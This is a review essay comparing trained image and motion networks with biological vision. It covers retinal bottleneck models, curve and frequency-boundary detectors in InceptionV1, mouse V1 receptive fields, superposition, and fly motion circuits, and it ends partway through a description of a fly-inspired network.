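Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*, built an image classifier with a narrow first stage. Its first two convolutional layers represent the retina. The remaining layers, up to four convolutional ones followed by two fully connected ones, represent the parts of the brain that recognise objects. Each convolutional layer has 32 channels (filters applied at every position in the image), except the second, the retina's output, which has 1, 2, 4 or 32 depending on the experiment.

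Lindsey and colleagues trained networks to sort small greyscale photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection, into ten classes such as frogs and trucks. For each design, they trained ten networks from different random starting points. They measured a unit's receptive field by calculating how much its response to a blank image would change if each pixel changed slightly. In principle, this gives the same map as a common method in physiology, which averages the faint random patterns that precede a neuron's spikes.

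Most filters at the retina's output were oriented when it had 32 channels, but with four or fewer they had a centre and a surround, and oriented filters appeared in the next layer instead. To measure how strongly units preferred one orientation, Lindsey and colleagues showed bars at every angle to networks with a single retinal channel. They divided each unit's response at its best orientation by its response at right angles to it, so a perfectly round filter would score 1.

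| Filters | Average ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Retina's output | 1.56 ± 0.22 |
| First layer after the retina | 3.05 ± 0.30 |
| Second layer after the retina | 2.57 ± 0.27 |
| Random noise, for comparison | 1.97 ± 0.08 |

The retinal filters were therefore rounder than chance would make them, though not perfectly round.

The narrow stage is narrow only in comparison with the layer that follows. On an image of 32 by 32 pixels, a single channel has 1,024 units, one per pixel, and four channels have 4,096. The next layer has 32,768. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that this expansion is the crucial factor. When they put two narrow layers in a row, to imitate the retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus, both developed centre-surround filters, and oriented filters appeared in the first wide layer after them, the same order as in mammals.

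Reducing the number of channels reduces both the number of units and the number of different filters. To separate these effects, Lindsey and colleagues let every unit in the retina learn its own filter, so that only the number of units was limited. That network had too many weights to train from scratch, so they first trained an ordinary 32-channel network and then replaced its retina. Centre-surround filters still emerged, and the units fell into two groups corresponding to ON and OFF cells.

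They also compared the wiring. The network's oriented units drew on rows of round retinal units, much as Hubel and Wiesel had proposed for simple cells. But with one retinal channel this match is almost guaranteed. To a first approximation, the receptive field of a unit in the next layer is a convolution:

$$F = W * C$$

where $C$ is the retinal filter and $W$ is the pattern of weights with which the unit reads the retina's output. If $C$ and $W$ were both round, $F$ would be round too. So once the retina has round filters and the next layer has oriented ones, the weights between them have to be oriented.

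### Why a narrow layer might favour round filters

Lindsey and colleagues treat centre-surround filters as an efficient way to pass information through a narrow layer. The filters largely whiten the image, as Olshausen and Field had done to their photographs before training. The researchers also replaced the retina of a deep network with its best linear approximation and retrained the rest. The first layer after this simplified retina still separated the ten classes much better than the first layer of a network without a narrow layer, so the linear filtering evidently helped prepare the input for later layers.

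However, oriented filters can also whiten an image. An example suggests why a network with one channel might need a round filter. The three-by-three filter described earlier gives 6 for a vertical bar and 0 for a horizontal one. If it were the only filter, the rest of the network would get almost no information about horizontal bars. A round filter with 8 in the centre and −1 everywhere else gives 6 for both. This reasoning is weaker for four channels, because their filters could have covered four orientations but still became round. Lindsey and colleagues showed the effect of width by experiment and did not derive the round shape mathematically.

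Working independently, Harris, Mihai and Hare (2019) repeated the experiment with colour images in *Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks*. They also matched the original accuracy curves on greyscale images, but needed some extra regularisation. When the colour network's retinal output was narrow, nearly all the units in that layer became colour-opponent, meaning that some colours raised their response above its resting level and others lowered it. The most common pairing was red against green, as in many primate ganglion cells. Randomly shuffling the colour channels of the input removed the colour opponency but left the units' opposing responses to light and dark gratings intact.

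Harris and colleagues' results confirm that a narrow layer reorganises the network, but they are weaker evidence about the shape of the filters. They class a unit as spatially opponent if some gratings raise its response and others lower it, a test that both oriented and round filters can pass.

### The depth of the later network

In a second set of experiments, Lindsey and colleagues varied the number of convolutional layers after the retina from zero to four. They measured how well a linear formula could predict the retinal units' responses from the pixels, how well a linear decoder could reconstruct the image from those responses, and how well a linear classifier could use the responses to tell the object classes apart.

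The retina became more linear and preserved more of the image when the network behind it was deeper, but its output separated the classes less well. With one retinal channel and four later convolutional layers, the linear formula accounted for about 90% of the variance. The retina did part of the recognition when the network behind it was shallow. Two fully connected layers classified images better from the output of a trained one-channel retina than from the raw pixels, even though both supplied 1,024 numbers.

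Lindsey and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between passing on the whole image and picking out the features that matter for the task. They predict that retinas should detect specific features in animals with little brain tissue for vision, and mostly relay the scene in animals with a large visual cortex. Some well-known cell types fit this prediction. The most common ganglion cell in the mouse, at 13% of the total, seems to detect predators overhead. In primates the most common type is the midget cell, which is close to linear and makes up about half of all ganglion cells and over 95% of those in the central retina. But primates and cats also have strongly nonlinear ganglion cells, and Lindsey and colleagues say that a proper comparison needs recordings from complete populations of cells in several species, all viewing the same natural scenes.

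Slapik (2025), in *Computational evidence for an inverse relationship between retinal and brain complexity*, tested the effect of depth in small classifiers with two to five layers and no bottleneck. In the shallowest networks, units in the first layer responded strongly to a small share of the images, and a linear classifier could read the object class from that layer most accurately. A nonlinear classifier did better in deeper networks than in shallow ones. These results extend the finding to other measures and another architecture. They follow partly from the design, though, because the two-layer network has only one layer after the first, so training directly rewards a first layer that a linear readout can use.

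Slapik made no comparison with recordings from animals. *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes* reports relevant recordings from ganglion cells in marmosets and mice during simulated natural shifts of gaze. In both species, ganglion cells combined their inputs nonlinearly, which produced correlated firing within and between cell types. A large visual cortex therefore doesn't guarantee a linear retina, although these results do not show whether nonlinear cells are less common in marmosets than in mice.

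### Noise and the cost of firing

There is an older explanation of centre-surround receptive fields that involves no object recognition. Karklin and Simoncelli (2011), in *Efficient coding of natural images with a population of noisy Linear-Nonlinear neurons*, modelled a population of units whose responses are

$$r_j = f_j\big(\mathbf{w}_j^{T}(\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{n}_x)\big)+n_r$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is an image patch, $\mathbf{w}_j$ is a filter, $f_j$ is a nonlinear function that the model also learns, and $\mathbf{n}_x$ and $n_r$ are noise in the input and the output. Training maximised

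$$I(X;R)-\sum_j \lambda_j\langle r_j\rangle$$

The first term is the mutual information between images and responses, which measures how much the responses reduce uncertainty about the image. The second term penalizes each unit's average firing rate with weight $\lambda_j$.

Karklin and Simoncelli used 100 units and patches of 16 by 16 pixels. With realistic amounts of noise, the filters had a centre and a surround and divided into ON and OFF types. Only 41 units were ON, and they had larger receptive fields than the OFF units, as in the primate retina. When the researchers reduced both kinds of noise to low levels, the filters became oriented, as they do in independent component analysis. Under noisy conditions, a population with these oriented filters needed about 50% more spikes than one with centre-surround filters to convey the same information.

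A calculation from Ocko, Lindsey and colleagues (2018), in *The emergence of multiple retinal cell types through efficient coding of natural movies*, shows part of the reason. It treats an image as a sum of waves with different spatial frequencies. In the simplest case, with one ganglion cell per photoreceptor and a cost proportional to the square of the firing rate, the best filter strength at each frequency is

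$$|F|^2=\frac{1}{Q}\left[H-\frac{1}{Q}\right]_+$$

where $Q$ measures how far the signal at that frequency exceeds the noise, $H$ is larger when firing is cheaper, and the plus sign means that negative values become zero. Suppose $H = 1$. A weak signal with $Q = 0.5$ gets a strength of 0, a moderate one with $Q = 2$ gets 0.25, and a strong one with $Q = 10$ gets 0.09.

Natural images have strong coarse detail and weak fine detail, so the best filter reduces the coarse detail, ignores the finest detail and emphasises the detail in between. A centre-surround filter does this. But the formula does not determine the filter's shape, because it gives only the strength of each wave and not where the waves line up. Karklin and Simoncelli make the same objection to earlier linear theories.

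Ocko and colleagues extended the calculation to movies and two types of cell, with a penalty proportional to firing rate. In the best solution, one type had small receptive fields and slow responses, like midget cells, and the other had large receptive fields and fast responses, like parasol cells, another common type in primates. Together, the two types needed 33% less firing than the best single type to reach the same reconstruction error. With one adjustable parameter, the theory closely predicted how the proportion of midget cells changes with cell density across the human retina. A nonlinear network trained to reconstruct movies developed centre-surround filters and split both types into ON and OFF versions, although its designers had fixed the number of types at four and paired them in advance.

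These models explain much more about the primate retina than Lindsey and colleagues' classifier does, including the difference in size between ON and OFF receptive fields and the proportions of cell types. The classifier has no time dimension, but it explains why round filters give way to oriented ones in the cortex. It also suggests a reason for differences between species, whereas Ocko and colleagues found no good match between their model and the mouse. Karklin and Simoncelli explicitly decline to treat low noise as an efficient-coding explanation of the cortex, because the cortex receives noise from all the earlier stages.

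Neither a narrow layer nor noise combined with a penalty on activity is enough to produce round filters in every network. Karklin and Simoncelli's model had 100 units for 256 pixels, a tighter limit than Lindsey and colleagues' single channel, yet its filters became oriented when noise was low. Lindsey and colleagues added noise to the images and a penalty on retinal activity in their wide network, and its filters remained oriented at every setting that still allowed it to do the task. The two models differ in too many other ways, including their objectives, to determine from these results what else is needed.

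Recordings from real retinas have also challenged the efficient-coding account, which holds that centre-surround receptive fields make the signals of different ganglion cells less redundant. Pitkow and Meister (2012), in *Decorrelation and efficient coding by retinal ganglion cells*, found that ganglion cells' spikes were less correlated than the images, but most of the reduction came from nonlinear processing rather than from the receptive fields.

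### Width, task and learning rule

When Lindsey and colleagues narrowed the network's first stage but kept the images, labels and training method the same, the filters changed from oriented to round. This is much better evidence that width affects filter shape than a resemblance between one trained network and one animal. It also shows that object recognition alone did not produce the match with the retina. The equivalent experiment is impossible in animals, because nobody can widen an optic nerve and let the retina evolve again. Motion networks laid out like the fly's eye allow similar comparisons with other anatomical constraints.

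Narrowing a layer also restricts the error signal used to adjust the weights before it, because standard gradient descent sends that signal backwards through the same layer. *Training Large Neural Networks With Low-Dimensional Error Feedback* (2025) separates the two effects by sending the error to the retinal layer along its own path. Restricting the number of dimensions in this signal produced centre-surround filters. When the network kept its narrow layer but received the full error signal, the retinal filters were orientation-selective. On this evidence, the limit on the error signal matters more than the limit on the visual information.

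If that result holds up, the optic nerve's limited capacity may not explain the network's round filters, even though narrowing the first stage reliably produces them. The need to save spikes cannot explain them either, because the original network had no noise and no penalty on activity. A limited error signal has no obvious counterpart in the animal, since researchers generally believe that the retina's receptive fields develop without such feedback.

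## Curve and frequency-boundary detectors in an image classifier

Lindsey and colleagues investigated their round filters by changing a network's design and training it again. In 2020 and 2021, a group at OpenAI instead studied a classifier that others had already designed. They picked out small families of units, measured their tuning as physiologists do with neurons, and then read the wiring from the weights. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) sets out the programme and defines a circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them, where a feature is usually a single unit but can be a combination of several.

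The classifier was InceptionV1, which Google researchers introduced in 2014 and trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs also used to train AlexNet. Its first three layers are ordinary convolutions. Each later layer has parallel branches with filters of different sizes. The best-studied units are in the fourth and fifth layers, called mixed3a and mixed3b.

### Measuring the curve detectors

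In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten units in layer mixed3b. They claim that each unit detects curves of one orientation, whatever their colour, brightness or texture, and that the ten together cover all orientations. The units respond most strongly to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels.

Cammarata and colleagues first used feature visualisation, which starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase one unit's response. The method always produced a curve, even when they added a term that rewarded different kinds of image. They regard this as causal evidence because each pixel changed only in ways that made the unit respond more. It is causal evidence for the image's effect on the unit, but the method does not measure the unit's effect on the rest of the network.

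An image built to produce an extreme response may also be unlike the images that activate the unit in practice. So Cammarata sorted more than 800 pieces of photographs by hand without seeing how unit 379 had responded to them. His categories were curves, imperfect curves, images with no curve, and curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation. Curves produced the strongest responses, and curves that were too flat or slightly turned produced weaker ones.

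But unit 379 responds in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. When the researchers weighted each response by its size, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's total output. They attributed the rest to noise and labelling errors, and a closer look at what had activated the unit revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. Even so, the claim that the unit detects only curves depends partly on how one interprets the other 45%.

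As in experiments on biological neurons, the researchers drew curves so that they could vary orientation and curvature separately. The best drawings raised a unit's response to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. Tightly bent curves activated units over a wider range of orientations than shallow ones, as one would expect, since a tight arc contains more directions than a nearly straight line.

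Cammarata and colleagues tested whether a unit would respond this way to any shape with edges at the right orientations. They drew corners, each made of two straight lines. The response was highest where the corner came closest to the preferred curve, and it rose further as they rounded the corner into an arc.

The researchers also rotated photographs that strongly activated one unit. As the photographs turned, that unit's response fell along a roughly bell-shaped curve while the response of the unit with the next orientation rose. The ten units left some gaps in the orientations they covered, two of them large. Other units in the layer, each of which responds to curves in two quite different orientations, partly filled these gaps.

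Barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could also shift a response by several standard deviations, so a smooth tuning curve makes these units look more regular than they are.

Neuroscientists had already found neurons that respond to curves in the visual cortex of animals. The classifier's curve detectors also respond to short lines at right angles to the curve, like the spokes of a wheel. Cammarata and colleagues mention that a similar method applied to a neuron in a macaque's area V4, a later stage of visual cortex, produced a circular shape with lines sticking out of it. They call this weak evidence, which seems right because it comes from one neuron and nobody has explained the effect in the network either.

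### How earlier units build a curve detector

The curve detectors in mixed3b get their main input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in mixed3a. Before the nonlinearity, the input to a unit that prefers orientation $\theta$ is

$$z_\theta = b + \sum_{\phi}\sum_{p} W_{\theta\phi}(p)\,a_\phi(p)$$

where $a_\phi(p)$ is the response at position $p$ of an earlier unit that prefers orientation $\phi$, and $W_{\theta\phi}(p)$ is the weight on that response. The positions form a grid of five by five.

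Olah and colleagues plotted the weights to a curve detector from an earlier curve detector with the same preferred orientation, and the positive weights formed an arc in the shape of the curve. The later unit therefore adds up evidence for short pieces of curve along the path of the whole curve, much as a simple cell in Hubel and Wiesel's scheme adds up inputs along a line. The weights from earlier units with the opposite orientation are negative along the same path.

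This inhibition would help explain why the curve detectors in mixed3b don't respond to curves that face the opposite way, although those in mixed3a respond to them weakly. Suppose each mixed3a unit outputs 1 for its preferred curve and 0.2 for the opposite one, and a mixed3b unit adds the matching input and subtracts the opposing one. The mixed3b unit then computes 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for its preferred curve and 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 for the opposite curve, and the nonlinearity sets the negative value to zero.

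The weights also rotate with the preferred orientation. If $R_\alpha$ turns a position around the centre of the grid by the angle $\alpha$, then

$$W_{\theta+\alpha,\,\phi+\alpha}(R_\alpha\,p) \approx W_{\theta\phi}(p)$$

For example, one curve detector might get strong excitation from a matching earlier unit to the left of the centre. A detector whose preferred curve is turned 90 degrees clockwise then gets similar excitation from an earlier unit above the centre, whose preferred feature is turned by the same amount. The network's design doesn't relate filters of different orientations, so this symmetry came from training. It allows one explanation to cover the whole family of curve detectors.

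The circuit starts with Gabor-like filters, which feed detectors of short line segments. Those detectors feed the line and early curve detectors. The complete circuit has around 50,000 weights.

The explanation simplifies the network in two ways. Each branch first compresses its input into a few channels, and the plotted weights are the product of this step's weights and the next step's, which ignores a nonlinearity in between. The explanation also does not account for many smaller weights, whose role Olah and colleagues say they do not understand.

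### A circuit written by hand

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their explanation by setting the weights of a small network by hand, using the principles they had found rather than copying the trained values. They showed drawn curves to these units and to InceptionV1's curve detectors, and the responses were approximately the same over a range of radii and orientations. The hand-made detectors were less robust to changes in colour and texture, so the explanation accounts for the units' preference for curves better than for their tolerance of such changes.

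The researchers had already found the proposed wiring in the original's weights, and the imitation shows that this wiring is enough to produce approximately the right responses, although similar tuning alone would not guarantee similar wiring. A harder test would be to replace the learned units with the hand-made ones and measure how much of InceptionV1's accuracy remains, which responses to drawn curves do not establish. For the next step in the chain, Olah and colleagues again rely on the weights, where units that detect circles and spirals take input from the curve detectors in the expected arrangement.

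Reading circuits by hand is slow. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) describes an automatic method that scores connections by their estimated importance to one feature and removes the unimportant ones. The aim is a sparse path through the network that gives nearly the same response for that feature as the full network.

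However, the small weights that such explanations leave out may matter. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) directly tests this in a newer type of image network. When the researchers kept only a circuit's features and disrupted all the others, the output was about as poor as with a random set of features of the same size. Restoring the most active 3 to 4% of the other features brought the output almost all the way back. With the random set, the output never recovered, however many other features the researchers restored. So the circuit contributed something specific, but it needed support from features outside the explanation.

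This result concerns a different architecture and circuits for abstract concepts. The hand-made curve network can at least run without the rest of InceptionV1. But its success with curves does not mean that the classifier could still recognise anything if only the explained circuits remained.

### Detecting a change from fine to coarse texture

Curves are an obvious thing for a visual system to detect, but *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of 15 units in mixed3a that the researchers had not expected. Each responds when one side of its receptive field contains fine detail (high spatial frequency) and the other contains coarse detail or blur (low spatial frequency).

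In photographs, these units often respond where a sharp object, such as the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head, stands in front of a blurred background. They also respond to frequency changes within an object, such as the change between the brushed metal of a music player and its shiny screen, so they do not detect only object boundaries.

Schubert and colleagues measured the units' tuning with images that had a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, varying the orientation and the ratio of the two frequencies. Each unit responded most strongly to a limited range of orientations, and together the units covered all 360 degrees.

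All the frequency-boundary detectors received their strongest weights from the same two groups of units in the previous layer, one responding to fine texture and the other to coarse texture. The researchers summarised each group as a single signal using non-negative matrix factorisation, which breaks a table of weights down into a few additive patterns. When they tested these signals with plain textures, one rose with fine detail and the other with coarse detail, and orientation made little difference to either.

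A detector combines the two signals in nearly opposite spatial arrangements. If $H(p)$ and $L(p)$ are the fine and coarse signals at position $p$, its input is roughly

$$z \approx b + \sum_p s(p)\,\big[H(p)-L(p)\big]$$

where $s(p)$ is positive on the side where the detector prefers fine texture and negative on the other side. The table shows a simplified case with one position on each side, with $s = +1$ on the left, $s = -1$ on the right, and $b = 0$. Fine texture gives $H - L = 1$, and coarse texture gives −1.

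| Left side | Right side | From the left | From the right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine | coarse | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| coarse | fine | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| fine | fine | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| coarse | coarse | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Only the first image produces a response after the nonlinearity sets negative totals to zero. The detector's orientation preference comes from the layout of $s$, because neither of its two input signals has much orientation preference.

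Eight of the 20 units in the next layer that rely most on this family help to detect boundaries. They often combine detectors that face opposite ways, so they respond to a change in texture whichever side is finer. Schubert and colleagues found similar detectors in three other image classifiers, about a third of the way through each.

### Two-part receptive fields in the mouse

Neuroscientists knew about Gabor filters in animals before researchers found them in artificial networks. Olah and colleagues suggested in 2020 that researchers might also find a feature in a network first and in animals later, and reported that some neuroscientists considered high-low frequency detectors a candidate. The best evidence so far comes from mouse primary visual cortex. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) looked for images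 that differ as much as possible but still excite the same neuron.

On the first day, the researchers showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice and recorded the activity of thousands of neurons with a microscope that detects calcium signals. Overnight, they trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response to a photograph. The predictions had a median noise-corrected correlation of 0.71 with the recordings across 33,714 neurons from 14 mice. Because these networks were fitted to the recordings, their agreement with the mouse is not a case of convergence. The researchers could use the networks in place of the neurons to test far more images than a mouse could watch.

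For each selected neuron, Ding and colleagues used the model to calculate the image that would excite it most. They then generated 20 images, as different from one another as possible, that should each produce at least 85% of the response to the most exciting image. The next day they showed these images to the same neurons. In 500 neurons from eight mice, the 20 images produced an average of 75% of the response to the most exciting one.

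For many neurons, the varied images all had the same pattern in one part of the receptive field and a texture that could shift freely in the other. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance. They tested it by constructing new images from a fixed pattern and random pieces of a single texture. In the mice, these images produced 86% of the response to the original varied images, while images that filled the whole receptive field with shifting texture produced only 31%. Removing the fixed pattern from the best image reduced the response to 74%, and removing the textured part reduced it to 33%.

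The neurons' spatial frequency preferences link them to InceptionV1. In a sample of 1,200 neurons from six mice, about 77% preferred finer detail in the shifting part than in the fixed part, and about 5% preferred the reverse. To study boundaries, the researchers took photographs of birds with hand-marked outlines and replaced the bird and the background with gratings.

| Preferred image | Share of mouse neurons, as predicted by the model |
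|---|---|
| Boundary between different spatial frequencies only | 39.2% |
| Boundary between different orientations only | 21.6% |
| Boundary between gratings that differ in both | 38.3% |

Most simulated simple and complex cells instead preferred an image with a single grating.

These boundary tests took place only in the model. The experiments in living mice confirm that the neurons have two-part receptive fields, but the evidence that they prefer boundaries between frequencies comes from the model's predictions for images unlike the photographs it learned from. Those predictions are more credible because the model predicted responses to the artificial images in the earlier experiments well, with a median correlation of about 0.75.

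Sophia Sanborn, one of Ding's co-authors, had discussed links to neuroscience with Olah's group before 2020, so the two projects were not completely separate. But the method for generating the varied images did not assume that the receptive field was divided or that frequencies differed, so it could easily have produced a different pattern.

The detectors' tuning matches that of the mouse neurons, but only loosely. InceptionV1's detectors respond to fine and coarse texture in general, while the mouse neurons prefer more specific textures. Replacing a neuron's preferred texture with one chosen for another neuron reduced its response to 74% of its original level, and replacing its fixed pattern with random pieces of photographs reduced it to 55%. Many of the mouse neurons also respond to boundaries between orientations. Most of the sampled mouse neurons prefer finer detail on one side, whereas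 in the network only a small family of specialised units does.

No study has yet shown a comparable match in wiring. Ding and colleagues analysed a connectome of mouse visual cortex and found that neurons tolerate more variation in the image than the neurons that send them input. This does not show whether a mouse neuron subtracts a coarse-texture signal from a fine-texture one, as the network's units do. The mouse and the network could also have this feature for different reasons, because camera focus makes blurred backgrounds common in a classifier's training photographs, and mice do not see through a camera lens.

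### Units with several meanings

Some units in InceptionV1 are harder to interpret than the curve detectors. Olah and colleagues describe one that responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualisation of this unit produced whiskers, furry legs and shiny bodywork, but nothing that the three have in common. The researchers call such units polysemantic. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships, which makes it very difficult to read an algorithm from the weights.

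"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" proposes that some units respond to unrelated things because of superposition, in which a network spreads a feature over several units that also detect other things. One middle layer of InceptionV1 has a unit that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no equivalent unit, and the car signal goes to a number of units that mainly detect dogs. This saves units and causes little confusion as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place.

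Superposition can hide a feature from anyone who studies one unit at a time. Suppose a layer has two units and represents three features that rarely occur together. Fur produces the responses (1, 0), leaves produce (0, 1), and a curve at a certain orientation produces (0.7, 0.7). A researcher who tests the units separately will find that each responds to two unrelated features. They will not find a curve detector, because the layer represents the curve as a direction in the space of responses that involves both units.

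Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, searched for such directions with a sparse autoencoder. Saxe and colleagues had trained sparse autoencoders on photographs, but Gorton trained one on the responses of a layer's units. The autoencoder describes these responses as a weighted sum of directions, just as Olshausen and Field's sparse coding describes an image as a weighted sum of patterns, and it has a similar penalty on activity. Each direction's weight measures how strongly one feature is present. For mixed3b, Gorton allowed eight times as many features as units, and used the branch with five-by-five filters, where earlier work had found most of the curve detectors.

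Gorton then tested the features with the same kind of drawn curves that Cammarata and colleagues had used. Some features closely matched the known curve units. Others responded to curves at orientations for which no unit existed, filling several gaps in the original family.

The autoencoder also split one of the units that respond to curves in two orientations, mainly into three features: one for each orientation and one for both. Gorton suspected that the combined feature came from a flaw in the method and trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties on activity. The combined feature became weaker and the separate ones stronger. This supports the suspicion, but it also means that the list of features depends on a setting the researcher chooses.

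These results leave the account of the ten original units largely intact, and Gorton's drawn-curve tests add some support for it. But the results undermine the assumption that a layer's units account for everything it represents. Cammarata and colleagues found no units for some curve orientations, yet the network could represent curves at several of them.

Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents selected examples rather than a systematic survey. Later experiments on all of mixed3b showed that many features are spread across branches. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its weight in the five-by-five branch, so an autoencoder trained on that branch alone will have missed some features. Gorton identified the new curve features by their tuning and did not trace their inputs, so it is not yet known whether the earlier line and curve detectors feed them with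 the same rotating pattern of weights.

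## Small motion-detecting networks laid out like the fly's eye

The fly's motion circuit is small and anatomists have mapped it in detail, so researchers can decide before training which unit stands for which neuron, and then see what training makes the unit do. This allows a more controlled comparison than with curve detectors, which researchers had to find by searching a trained classifier for units that looked familiar.

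### Three inputs to each T4 and T5 cell

A fly's eye is a grid of small lenses, and the layers of neurons behind it are arranged in matching columns, one for each point in the visual field. T4 and T5 cells are the first neurons in this pathway to respond selectively to the direction of motion. Each type has four subtypes, which respond most strongly to upward, downward, leftward and rightward motion respectively. Each cell receives input from about three neighbouring columns.

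In *Complementary mechanisms create direction selectivity in the fly*, Haag, Arenz and colleagues (2016) used a telescope to shine light onto single columns while recording calcium signals from individual T4 cells that prefer upward motion. They lit neighbouring columns one after the other and compared the response with the sum of the responses to each pulse alone. The response was larger than the sum when the light moved upwards through the lower part of the receptive field, and smaller when it moved downwards through the upper part. A T4 cell therefore seems to combine the correlator's enhancement of preferred motion with the Barlow-Levick model's suppression of motion in the opposite direction.

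Haag and colleagues summarised this in a model with three inputs, which is roughly

$$R = \frac{E \times D}{S}$$

where $D$ is the fast signal from the central column, and $E$ and $S$ are delayed signals from the columns on either side. With both flanks, the model responded strongly to gratings that drifted in its preferred direction and hardly at all to the opposite direction. With either flank missing, the two responses were almost equal. But this difference between the models largely vanished after the subtraction of two detectors with opposite preferences, so it would be hard to discover the third input from neurons further downstream.

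Gruntman, Romani and Reiser (2019), in *The computation of directional selectivity in the Drosophila OFF motion pathway*, measured voltage with electrodes in 17 T5 cells. They found fast excitation around the centre of the receptive field and slower, longer-lasting inhibition on the side that motion in the preferred direction reaches last. The response to a pair of dark flashes was often smaller than the sum of the responses to each flash alone, but never larger. A model with only fast excitation and slow inhibition, fitted to the responses to stationary flashes, predicted the responses to moving bars and gratings.

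The two groups agree about the fast centre and the slow suppressing flank, but disagree about enhancement. They recorded from different cell types, although Gruntman and colleagues had earlier found a similar receptive field in T4. Stimulus size may explain some conflicting results in this field, but Gruntman's group saw no enhancement even with wide bars. Another possibility is that calcium signals exaggerate large responses. If calcium rose with the square of the voltage, two flashes that each raised the voltage by 1 would each give a calcium signal of 1 but together give 4 instead of 2, so simple addition of voltages would look like enhancement.

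Mano, Creamer and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting individual neural responses with anatomically constrained task optimization*, list five properties of T4 and T5 cells that the two-input correlator leaves unexplained:

- The central input is fast, both flanking inputs are slow, and one flank has the opposite effect to the other two inputs.
- Separate cells detect moving light edges and moving dark edges.
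- The cells also respond to stationary edges, provided that the light and dark sides are the right way round.
- A grating that drifts in the non-preferred direction reduces the response to another grating that drifts in the preferred direction at the same time. This is opponent suppression.
- The four cells that detect horizontal motion at one place are rarely active together during natural scenes.

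### The best estimate from noisy signals

An older line of theory concerns what an ideal motion detector would compute. Flies are worth comparing with this ideal because their motion vision is very precise. Bialek (2026), in *Optimization principles, revisited*, describes recordings from H1, a motion-sensitive neuron in large flies. An observer could tell from a single interval between two of its spikes, with about 75% reliability, whether the scene had jumped by 0.12 or 0.24 degrees. The difference is about a tenth of the spacing between neighbouring photoreceptors.

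Potters and Bialek (1994), in *Statistical Mechanics and Visual Signal Processing*, treated motion detection as a problem of statistical estimation. The estimate with the smallest average squared error is the mean of all possible velocities, each weighted by its probability given the visual signals:

$$\hat v = \int v\,P(v \mid \text{signals})\,dv$$

A simplified case shows how the answer depends on noise. Let $C_x$ be the rate at which contrast changes across space and $C_t$ the rate at which it changes over time. If an image moves rigidly, $C_t = -v\,C_x$, so dividing one by the other gives the exact velocity. Now suppose that $C_t$ also contains random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and that velocities follow a bell curve around zero with variance $s^2$. The best estimate becomes

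$$\hat v = \frac{-C_x\,C_t}{C_x^2 + \sigma^2/s^2}$$

When the signal is clean, the noise term is negligible and the formula reduces to the ratio $-C_t/C_x$. When the signal is weak, the denominator is nearly constant, so the estimate is proportional to the product of the two derivatives, which is approximately what a correlator computes.

For example, let the true velocity be 2 and $\sigma^2/s^2$ be 1. A high-contrast image with $C_x = 10$ and $C_t = -20$ gives an estimate of 1.98. A low-contrast image with $C_x = 0.1$ and $C_t = -0.2$ gives only 0.02, and doubling its contrast almost quadruples the estimate. Bialek had pointed out in *Thinking about the brain* (2002) that the best estimator has this systematic error because removing it would increase the random errors, so the correlator's confusion of contrast with speed is not necessarily a defect.

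The theory predicts that a fly will switch from the product to the ratio when the signal becomes clean. Clark and Fitzgerald describe an experiment that looked for this switch in fly neurons using gratings with a wide range of brightness and contrast. The neurons' tuning remained like a correlator's across that range.

Flies may seldom encounter signals clean enough to make switching worthwhile. For *Optimal Local Estimates of Visual Motion in a Natural Environment* (2021), Sinha, Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck built a camera with the geometry of a blowfly's eye and attached gyroscopes to measure how it turned. Sinha then waved the camera while walking through a wood for half an hour at midday. The researchers averaged the recorded velocities for each combination of spatial and temporal change in brightness, which gave the best local estimate without assuming a formula. Most of the data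 fell where this estimate behaved like the product, and signs of the ratio appeared only at unusually steep changes in brightness. Motion in other directions, such as tilting, was one source of noise. A shortage of photons was not the main source, because the camera collected plenty of light.

This theory gives a reason for the correlator's multiplication but does not explain why the fly has separate cells for light and dark edges. Fitzgerald and Clark modified the correlator in several ways and tuned each version to estimate the speed of moving photographs. One version, with an added detector for three-point correlations, estimated speed more accurately and correctly predicted which way flies turn in response to patterns that contain only such correlations, although it underestimated how strongly they turn. Another version, which reshaped the input signals before the correlator, was also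 more accurate but did not reproduce the flies' turning responses to these patterns, so improving a model's accuracy does not always make it behave more like the fly.

### Training a network with the fly's inputs

Mano and colleagues fixed the layout of a small network and let training determine how its units processed signals. They made the training data from 241 panoramic photographs of natural environments, blurred to match the fly's optics. They slid each panorama sideways at a randomly varying speed with a standard deviation of 100 degrees per second, typical of a walking fly's turns. The speed's correlation with its earlier values halved every 200 milliseconds, so only recent signals were useful.

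Each unit received signals from three points 5 degrees apart, about the spacing of neighbouring columns, and had access to the last 300 milliseconds. In the simplest version, a unit filters its three inputs over time, adds the results, and sets negative totals to zero:

$$u^{+} = \max\big(0,\; f_1 * s_1 + f_2 * s_2 + f_3 * s_3 + b\big)$$

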